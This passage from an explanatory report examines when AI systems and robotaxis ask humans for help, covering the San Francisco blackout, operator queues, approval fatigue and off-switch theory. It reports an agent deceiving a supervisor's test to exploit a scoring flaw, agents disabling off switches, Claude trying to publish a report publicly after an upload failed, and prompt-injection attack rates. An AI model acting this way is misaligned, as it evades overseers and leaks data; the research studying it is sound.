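Kosoy's agent can outperform an advisor who is safe but often mediocre, which is a stronger guarantee than matching the mentor. But the bound on its regret grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses and other constants ignored, the bound guarantees nothing until the agent looks about a trillion steps ahead. Cohen and Hutter's lists can include every computable world, so their assumptions are much milder, but no computer could carry out the calculations in general.

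Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply similar caution to an agent that only imitates a person. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the person assigns to it, and asks the person the rest of the time. If one model gives "pass" 70% and "wait" 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the agent passes 60% of the time, waits 30% and asks 10%. Cohen and colleagues prove that events that are unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely, within a bound, with the imitator in charge. In a toy example with about half a million models, the agent asked an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps.

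### About as safe as the mentor

Low regret means the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor, who may not be safe. Suppose the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round. Over 10,000 rounds, the mentor has a 37% chance of avoiding one. An agent with a regret of 0.01 has a 36% chance, so it will probably cause a catastrophe even though its regret is low. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and may be better avoided if no such mentor exists.

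The theorems also assume that the mentor answers every question immediately and keeps to the same policy, however many questions the system asks. These assumptions fail for a remote operator who replies after 30 seconds or a driver who makes more mistakes when tired.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent with no mentor. It can follow a policy that works well in familiar situations, or do nothing, which always gives zero reward. Their agent acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones to limit the possible harm, and stops acting where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would help. The approach also works only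 if doing nothing is safe, so it does not apply to a car already in the oncoming lane.

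## One operator shared by many machines

The theorems about mentors assume that someone answers every request for help immediately. This is roughly true when one person helps one machine, but in large fleets each operator serves many vehicles. One car's request can then delay help for another, so a rule for when to ask that works for a single car may fail for a fleet.

### The San Francisco blackout

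On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car could ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, then wait for the answer. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still in traffic.

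The times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. One is Waymo's own (Waymo, 2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), also covers the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
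| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of Waymo incidents than at any other time that day |

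Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. The count also doesn't show how long the cars waited beyond two minutes.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Emergency crews who needed Waymo to move its cars therefore had to wait in a second queue.

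Early explanations differed. Some experts told Axios that the cars might have lost their phone connection to the remote staff. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* also considered whether the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo later blamed the number of requests.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. City records support his point about timing, since they show that firefighters had to move a Waymo more than three hours before the suspension. Many of the reports came after the suspension, because ending new rides does not remove the cars already on the streets.

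The cars' design also contributed, because it left them standing in traffic until someone answered. Smith, a legal scholar, says a car arguably falls short of "level 4" if it pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not. Level 4 is the industry's label for vehicles that can reach a safe state without a person's help. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who answers the car at the back of such a jam can't get it moving until the car at the front moves.

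Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was now refining them to suit its current scale. In effect, the checks were a tentative limit on autonomy, meant for a small fleet, that remained after the fleet had grown.

### How a backlog forms

A hypothetical example shows why the backlog can appear so suddenly. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and its operators can clear 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car requests help about once an hour, so the operators receive about 13 requests a minute. Random clustering hardly matters, because if the requests are independent, more than 25 arrive in only about one minute in 700.

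Then the power fails, and each car sends a request every five minutes. The 800 cars now send 160 a minute, so the backlog starts to grow by 120 a minute.

The queue grows more slowly as it gets longer, because waiting cars do not send new requests. It levels off when 600 cars are waiting and 200 are driving, since 200 cars that each send a request every five minutes send exactly 40 a minute. From then on, each car repeatedly drives for five minutes and waits for 15. The queue reaches 500 cars after nine minutes, so a company that takes an hour to react will find most of its fleet already stopped.

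| How often each car asks | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting in the end | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60 minutes | 13 | Almost none | Very short |
| Every 30 minutes | 27 | Almost none | Very short |
| Every 10 minutes | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Every 5 minutes | 160 | 600 | 15 minutes |

Hiring more operators is an expensive way to prevent this. In the last case, doubling the number of operators would still leave 400 cars waiting five minutes each. Avoiding a backlog would take four times the original number, and most of those operators would have little to do on a normal day. The company could instead reduce the number of requests, or take cars off the road before they get stuck.

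Each car in the example may be following a rule that makes sense for one car. For the car behind the parked truck, asking for help had an expected penalty of 3, compared with 5 for going alone. If each minute of waiting adds 1, a 15-minute queue raises the penalty for asking to 18, and the car should go alone. A car that still uses the figure of 3 will keep asking.

The answer also depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a failure meant a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the expected loss would be 50 from going alone and 27 from asking, even with the queue, so the car should wait. A company therefore cannot solve the problem by telling every car to stop asking when the operators are busy.

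A car that asks for help waits for an answer and also delays every car behind it, and a rule designed for one car and one person doesn't count that second delay. At 40 requests a minute, each request takes 1.5 seconds of the operators' combined time. With 600 cars in the queue, one needless question at the front adds a total of 15 minutes of waiting across the cars behind it.

### What changed in 2026

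By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and should make them ask less often. In the invented example, these changes would help the company react within the first few minutes and reduce requests, which is more effective than adding a few operators.

Waymo apologised at a San Francisco hearing for the disruption its stalled robotaxis caused during a December power outage, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its disabled cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that people had to move more than 60 of the cars.

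California also tightened its rules. Companies must now answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless vehicles, and that companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

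These deadlines should shorten the queue that the dispatchers faced, but they do not apply to a car's own requests for help. The state's power to limit a company's fleet size, reported by CDLLife, could matter more for those requests. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, had called for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The city had asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and for joint exercises to test them.

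Waymo has since become quicker to suspend service, at least in bad weather. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company stopped service on 18 November after flooded streets had trapped several cars and caused traffic jams. Five days later, it stopped all service in the city at 4 a.m., ahead of the next storms, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Koopman had recommended stopping early, which keeps cars from getting stuck but also cancels trips they could have completed without help.

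### How companies staff remote assistance

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) compares the replies and adds some figures that the companies supplied later. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help. Markey then urged federal officials to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

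Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures, with about 70 remote assistance workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per person. About half of these workers are in the Philippines. Waymo says in its letter that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the cars settle the vast majority of their requests themselves before anyone replies. That average describes ordinary days and gives little idea of the wait during a surge.

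A commentator quoted by Human Progress takes the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is probably true, but the ratio only loosely limits how often the cars could be asking for help. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 8,400 an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. The real rate may be far lower, but Waymo treats it as a trade secret. The commentator also says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

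At six of the seven companies, remote staff only advise the vehicle, which decides whether and how to follow the advice. Tesla's staff can also drive the car as a last resort. The table includes the one-way transmission delay between vehicle and operator, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
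| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, when everything else has failed | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | Up to 333 ms |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Usually 100–140 ms, up to 500 ms |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |

Waymo told Markey that it had never used its creeping tool outside training.

Markey's office considers the variation in these delays a safety concern. Delay matters a great deal when a person is steering, but less when the vehicle keeps steering and braking while it waits for advice. The wait for a free operator can be far longer than these delays. The 15-minute wait in the invented example is 3,600 times as long as Waymo's delay from abroad.

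Companies also differ in how they prepare for slow answers. An Aurora truck that gets no response is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis guards directly against a backlog because it limits the fleet to what the staff can handle.

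Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. This is one of the few reported trends, but the figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total fell.

### Sharing one person among several agents

Researchers had studied how to divide an operator's time among robots before driverless taxis made the problem visible. Wang and colleagues, who study the same question for software agents, summarise three approaches. Dahiya and colleagues (2022) gave each robot a priority score, called a Whittle index, which reflects how much it would gain from the operator's attention now. Cai and colleagues (2022) planned a schedule for robots that can finish their tasks alone but work faster with help. Costen and colleagues (2024)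 had robots bid for an operator whose ability was uncertain, so each bid had to account for both the direct benefit of help and what the robots would learn about the operator.

In Wang and colleagues' own model, agents can sometimes remove their need for help. Each agent has one task, lacks one piece of information, and may have other work that doesn't depend on that information. In each period it can search old records, do its other work or wait. It can also send the person a question, which stays open while the agent does something else. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. A central controller makes all the decisions and tries to minimize the total cost.

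Single-system rules for asking already allow for the fact that a failed search makes the next one less promising. The model expresses this exactly. Let p be the chance that the answer is in the records at all, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The numerator is the chance that the answer is in the records, the first k searches missed it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first k searches failed for any reason. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the formula gives the 30%, 21% and 14% mentioned earlier for the first three searches.

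Suppose an agent has no other work and has already asked its question. Each period of delay counts as a loss of 1 unit, an answer from the person as 1 and a search as 0.1. The person is available half the time, so the average wait is two periods. A successful search would avoid both the answer and the wait, saving 3 units in total, so searching is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or 3.3%. That chance is 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five, so the agent should stop searching after five failures.

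How soon the agent should first ask depends on the penalty for notifying the person. If that penalty is 1.5 units or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. If it is 8 units, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

A small example shows how other work can tip the balance towards asking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records and a single search is enough to settle it. A notification costs 1 unit, and the other costs are as before. The expected total costs are:

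| Other work left | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work loses nothing by searching before it asks a person. If it has other work, searching takes time away from that work, but waiting for an answer does not. An agent with other work should therefore ask at once, and search only if the person turns out to be unavailable. If the search succeeds, it withdraws the question.

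The chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, so a company that judged its agents by how rarely they ask would prefer the costlier policy. But the advantage in this example is slight, and the two policies would tie if an answer cost the person 1.2 units instead of 1. The result therefore depends on a good estimate of the cost of an interruption.

### Why no ranking of individual agents is enough

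A simple way to share an operator is to score each question and answer the highest-scoring one first, as with the Whittle index for robots. Wang and colleagues used a three-task counterexample to prove that, in their model, no score based only on an agent's own task always picks the best question.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
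| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available, and searches, notifications and answers add very little to the total cost. With only A and B, the expected total cost is 6.10 if A is answered first and 6.14 if B is, because A is urgent and making B wait one more period adds little.

When C joins them, answering B first becomes better, at 7.36 against 7.65. C needs the person whatever happens. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and then both B and C have to wait for the person. If the person answers B while A searches, A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A score would therefore have to rank A above B without C and B above A with C, even though neither A nor B has changed.

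A similar effect probably occurs on a blocked street, where the value of answering one car's request for help depends on how many others are stuck behind it.

### Pairwise coordination

The controller could in principle calculate the best decision for all the tasks together, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates the answer with smaller problems that a computer can solve exactly:

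1. It calculates the lowest expected cost of each task as if that task had a person to itself.
2. It calculates the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks that share one person.
3. It subtracts the two separate costs from the cost of the pair. The difference is the price of sharing.
4. It estimates the future cost of any situation by adding up the separate costs and the prices of all pairs.
5. In each period, it picks the decisions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

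Suppose two agents can only wait for the person, who is available half the time. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The person should answer the agent with the higher penalty first, which makes the other wait two extra periods on average, so the penalty for sharing is 2. Adding these sharing penalties to the estimate makes the controller send fewer questions and order more searches when many agents need the person. With 48 tasks, there are 1,128 pairs, and a decision took about 44 milliseconds on a personal computer.

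The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. If no further search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum. Wang and colleagues tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from pairwise coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise coordination | 0.07% | |
| Same method without prices for sharing | 1.24% | 1.1% |
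| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |

The savings of 18% to 31% are relative to simple rules that do not weigh searching against asking. The version without prices for sharing does nearly as well in these small cases, so most of the improvement comes from weighing the two well for each task. The prices matter more as more tasks compete for the person, and adding them saved 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks.

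Wang and colleagues also ran the policy with real language-model agents that had to choose suppliers for a manager. The agents made no mistakes, so any difference in cost came from the coordination. When searches were expensive, the prices for sharing cut costs by an average of 11.2% if the manager was available a quarter of the time, but saved nothing if the manager was always available. The 11.2% average comes from ten sets of four tasks, and the savings varied widely between sets.

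Several of the policy's assumptions don't fit a fleet of cars, so it can't be used there as is. It handles a fixed batch of tasks, while cars keep sending new requests. Its agents never act on a guess, but a car can treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop without waiting for confirmation. In the model, each agent's search also succeeds or fails independently of the others', whereas a blackout can make hundreds of cars unsure for the same reason.

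The controller also needs an estimate of the probability that the person will be available. Wang and colleagues tested errors of 0.2 in that probability, along with errors in the other estimates. The average cost never rose more than 0.74% above the optimum, though in the worst single case it was about 10% above. When the estimate of availability was 0.2 too low, the controller did slightly worse than the version that ignores sharing. The error could be much larger during a surge, because an operator who was free most of the time may suddenly have hundreds of requests waiting.

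## When human help is unreliable, and what happens to human control

An operator with an empty queue can still give a bad answer. The ask-or-act inequality uses a fixed number for r, the chance of failure with help, but r depends on how alert the person is, how well they understand the situation and how recently they have practised. In the parked-truck example, the car fails 5% of the time alone, a failure does 100 units of harm, and asking for help is as bad as 2 units of harm. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if r is below 3%.

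### Why people make poor backups

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The person then has little to do until something difficult happens. Bainbridge warned that even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor an almost unchanging display for more than about half an hour. To take over, the person also needs to know what has been happening. She described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver who looks up from a phone two seconds before an obstacle has no time to do this.

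Skills also fade without use, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training people. As a system learns to ask for help less often, its operator gets less practice, yet the system will still need that person in the hardest cases. If r rises from 1% to 4% in the parked-truck example, the expected cost with help rises from 3 to 6. The car would then do better alone, even though its own driving has not improved.

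People also tend to trust machines more than they should. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites research in which drivers with automated assistance ignored warnings and took longer to react to emergencies. Shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president tested the system and reported that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The driver in that crash was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep their hands on the wheel. The regulator NHTSA later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role.

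A system's good record can make human oversight less reliable. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* describes how people who oversee a reliable system become complacent, rely on it too much or hesitate to contradict it. Their attention may therefore be at its lowest when a rare failure occurs.

Dedicated remote operators make mistakes too. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash report that Tesla filed with NHTSA about a car that had stopped on a dead-end street in Houston. A remote operator took control, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla had reported two earlier incidents involving remote intervention, in July 2025 and January 2026, but this was the first report to list the driver as remote. Three incidents are too few to give a crash rate, especially as Tesla does not disclose how often its remote staff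 intervene. They drive only when everything else has failed, so they get the hardest cases, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

### Approval by habit

People who supervise software agents may have too much to do, since an agent can ask them to approve hundreds of commands a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

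Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe. To test more directly whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

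They refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier rather than a person checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught just 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so a tired reviewer added little as a second check.

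The testers had no code of their own at risk, and developers protecting real projects would probably be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product. The study tested the classifier only on dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, Anthropic has separately reported that auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of safe actions in real use. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it.

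Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The number of prompts seems to affect how often people refuse dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a dangerous command would do 1,000 units of harm, a review prevents 170 units on average at the start and 50 later. A needless prompt therefore lowers the value of later ones, much as a needless request lengthens the queue for other cars. A rule that weighs each question separately doesn't account for this effect.

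Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. However, when Claude asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Some of these users may just want something different, but the figure suggests that people read questions that are rare and matter to them.

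Habitual approval is especially misleading for a system that learns from people's responses. A coding agent with a 3% refusal rate would qualify to work unsupervised under either limit used in the competence-aware driving simulations (15% and 5%), even if its users had not read the prompts.

### The off-switch calculation

Suppose an agent can take an action with a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. The agent could instead propose the action and let the user stop it, and a stopped action is worth 0. A user who always judges correctly would allow every good action and stop every bad one, so deferring would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

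If the user errs with probability e, some good actions do not happen and some bad ones do:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth 5 if the user errs 10% of the time and 1 if the user errs half the time. It is better than acting as long as the user errs less than 40% of the time.

The limit of 0.4 is also the agent's chance of being wrong. With these payoffs, an agent that expects an action to do more good than harm should defer only if the user is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. For example, an agent that is 95% sure should defer only to a user who is wrong less than 5% of the time. Learning-to-defer methods make the same comparison but add a penalty for asking.

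In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled whether a robot would disable its own off switch. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. They proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan might be either good or bad. If such a person switches the robot off, the robot learns that its plan was bad.

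With a fallible person, the result depends on how closely their decisions follow the value of the plan. If a bell curve describes the robot's beliefs about that value, then

gain from deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of a correction

Here μ is the average value the robot expects, σ² is the variance of its beliefs, and responsiveness is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the plan's value. A correction is any decision against the robot's best guess. If lightning triggered the off switch, and was as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, responsiveness would be zero and waiting could only do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

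*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that bell-curve beliefs and this simple pattern of human error are usually unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The pattern of error matters for approval fatigue, where people rarely refuse anything. Suppose a user wrongly refuses 3% of good actions and, like Anthropic's testers, allows 86% of bad ones. Deferring is then worth about 2.4 in the example above, barely more than acting, so subtracting even a small amount for the user's time would cancel the difference.

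### Obedience when the model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the question from stopping to orders in general. Its robot learns a person's preferences from their orders, then does what it estimates the person would like best, even if that differs from the latest order. With a correct model, such a robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right. For example, a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

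The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out features that matter to the person. In simulations, such a robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still did better than one that obeyed blindly. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. This advice conflicts with the reasons for keeping a competence-aware system's model small.

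They also propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether its own estimates would have led it to do the same. After learning from a single order, a robot of their design should nearly always agree with that order. Frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing something, in which case it should go on obeying.

The off-switch calculation has a similar weakness because it depends on the agent's own estimates. Suppose the user's actual error rate is 10%, which makes deferring worth 5. An agent that doesn't understand the reasons for some refusals may count them as mistakes and estimate the error rate at 45%. It then values deferring at 1.5 and acts instead, which is worth only 2.

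Overconfidence has the same effect. If the agent is 95% sure of an action that is actually good 60% of the time, it values acting at 9 and deferring at 8.5, so it again acts and loses 3 units compared with deferring. The errors that make an agent dangerous can therefore also remove its reason to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. The toddler example shows that this uncertainty may not be enough.

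Making an agent doubt itself more than the evidence warrants is not a good solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it gave the robot more reason to defer but made it less useful, and that the loss was greater when the robot had more options. They also note that their robot can learn about the person's wishes only through the off switch. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs and then decide for itself.

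### Assistance and authority

In all these models, the person's judgement matters because it improves results. A system should need less of this assistance as its skill improves, but human authority, the right to decide, does not have to decrease with it. A robotaxi that has needed no help for a year should still leave an area that emergency officials have closed, and a coding agent that no longer asks about routine commands should still stop when its user interrupts. The systems that Basich and colleagues describe must also respect limits without knowing the reasons for them.

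One way to protect human authority is to rank it above the task. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a 37-page draft published in September for public comment, takes this approach. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the company intends the code to guide the development of its models from 2027.

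An incident at Anthropic shows why a company might want such a rule. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Publishing would have completed the task of getting the report to its readers, but it would also have leaked the data.

The main advantage of a fixed ranking is that it does not depend on the agent's estimates. In the off-switch example, always deferring gains 3 units when the agent is overconfident and the user errs 10% of the time. It loses 1 unit when the user errs half the time, because deferring is then worth 1 and acting is worth 2. If these are the only cases in which the rule changes the outcome, always deferring does better on average as long as overconfident agents are more than a third as common as users who err half the time. These payoffs are invented. The case for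 deferring is stronger where a wrong action does lasting damage and a wrong refusal only causes delay.

Deferring can also do serious harm. During the San Francisco blackout, cars waiting for confirmation blocked traffic. Some orders also come from people with no authority to give them, such as a child in a car or a stranger who plants instructions on a web page for an agent to find. An agent that obeyed every instruction it read would be less safe than one that sometimes refused. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in none of 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic review.

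Much of this harm is avoidable if the ranking applies to orders to stop from people entitled to give them, and if stopping means reaching a safe state. A car would pull over instead of halting in the oncoming lane. It also would not have to ask about every dark traffic light, because obeying an order to stop does not require asking for permission before acting. The toddler and the child would have no authority under this rule, but their parents would. Orders to do something still need more judgement, since carrying out a bad one can be much worse than a delay.

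### How learning can turn against overrides

Even if designers rank human control first, the way a system learns can undermine it. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each trip it completes on a supervised street, but the supervisor stops half its trips, and those earn nothing. It averages 5 points there and 7 on another street where nobody is watching. If the robot learns from the stopped trips as well as the completed ones, it will choose the unsupervised street. If the supervisor was stopping it for driving too close to pedestrians, it will keep doing that where nobody can intervene.

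*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to design an agent that learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. An agent that got credit for what a person achieved after taking over could learn to provoke takeovers, which would be a form of improper reliance.

Orseau and Armstrong propose that the agent learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Some standard methods already do this. Q-learning, for example, values an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice at the next step, so a person's interruption at that step does not lower the value. Sarsa instead uses the action actually taken next, so interruptions do affect what it learns, but Orseau and Armstrong showed how to change this. The agent still needs enough uninterrupted experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent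 Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that interruptions can become almost certain in the long run but cannot happen all the time during learning.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies situations in which the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. In one experiment, an agent could do a task either in a simulation or in reality, and it could exploit a flaw in the scoring. Doing the task honestly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first tested it in the simulation. If it exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

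| Learning method | What the agent learned to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and a version of Sarsa that ignores overrides | Choose reality and exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Sarsa that learns from the actions really carried out | Stay in the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploit the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward | Behave well in the supervisor's test, then exploit the flaw in reality | 3 |

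None of these agents learned to do the real task honestly, which would have scored 2. The agent that deceived the supervisor scored highest. Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring agents are arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the scoring obvious to the supervisor.

Agents that ignore overrides may also ignore harmful changes to their own behaviour. In a second test, the agents that had left their off switch alone drank a virtual whisky that made their later moves erratic, because they ignored anything that changed their actions. The agents that avoided the whisky had disabled the switch. Designers can get the right behaviour in both tests only if they can tell the learner which changes to take into account and which to ignore.

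### Overrides in the competence-aware system

A competence-aware system learns from overrides how much help to use, so it cannot ignore them. Each override also carries a penalty of 10 units, which the planner tries to avoid. In the navigation simulation, this led to harmless detours around downtown Amherst.

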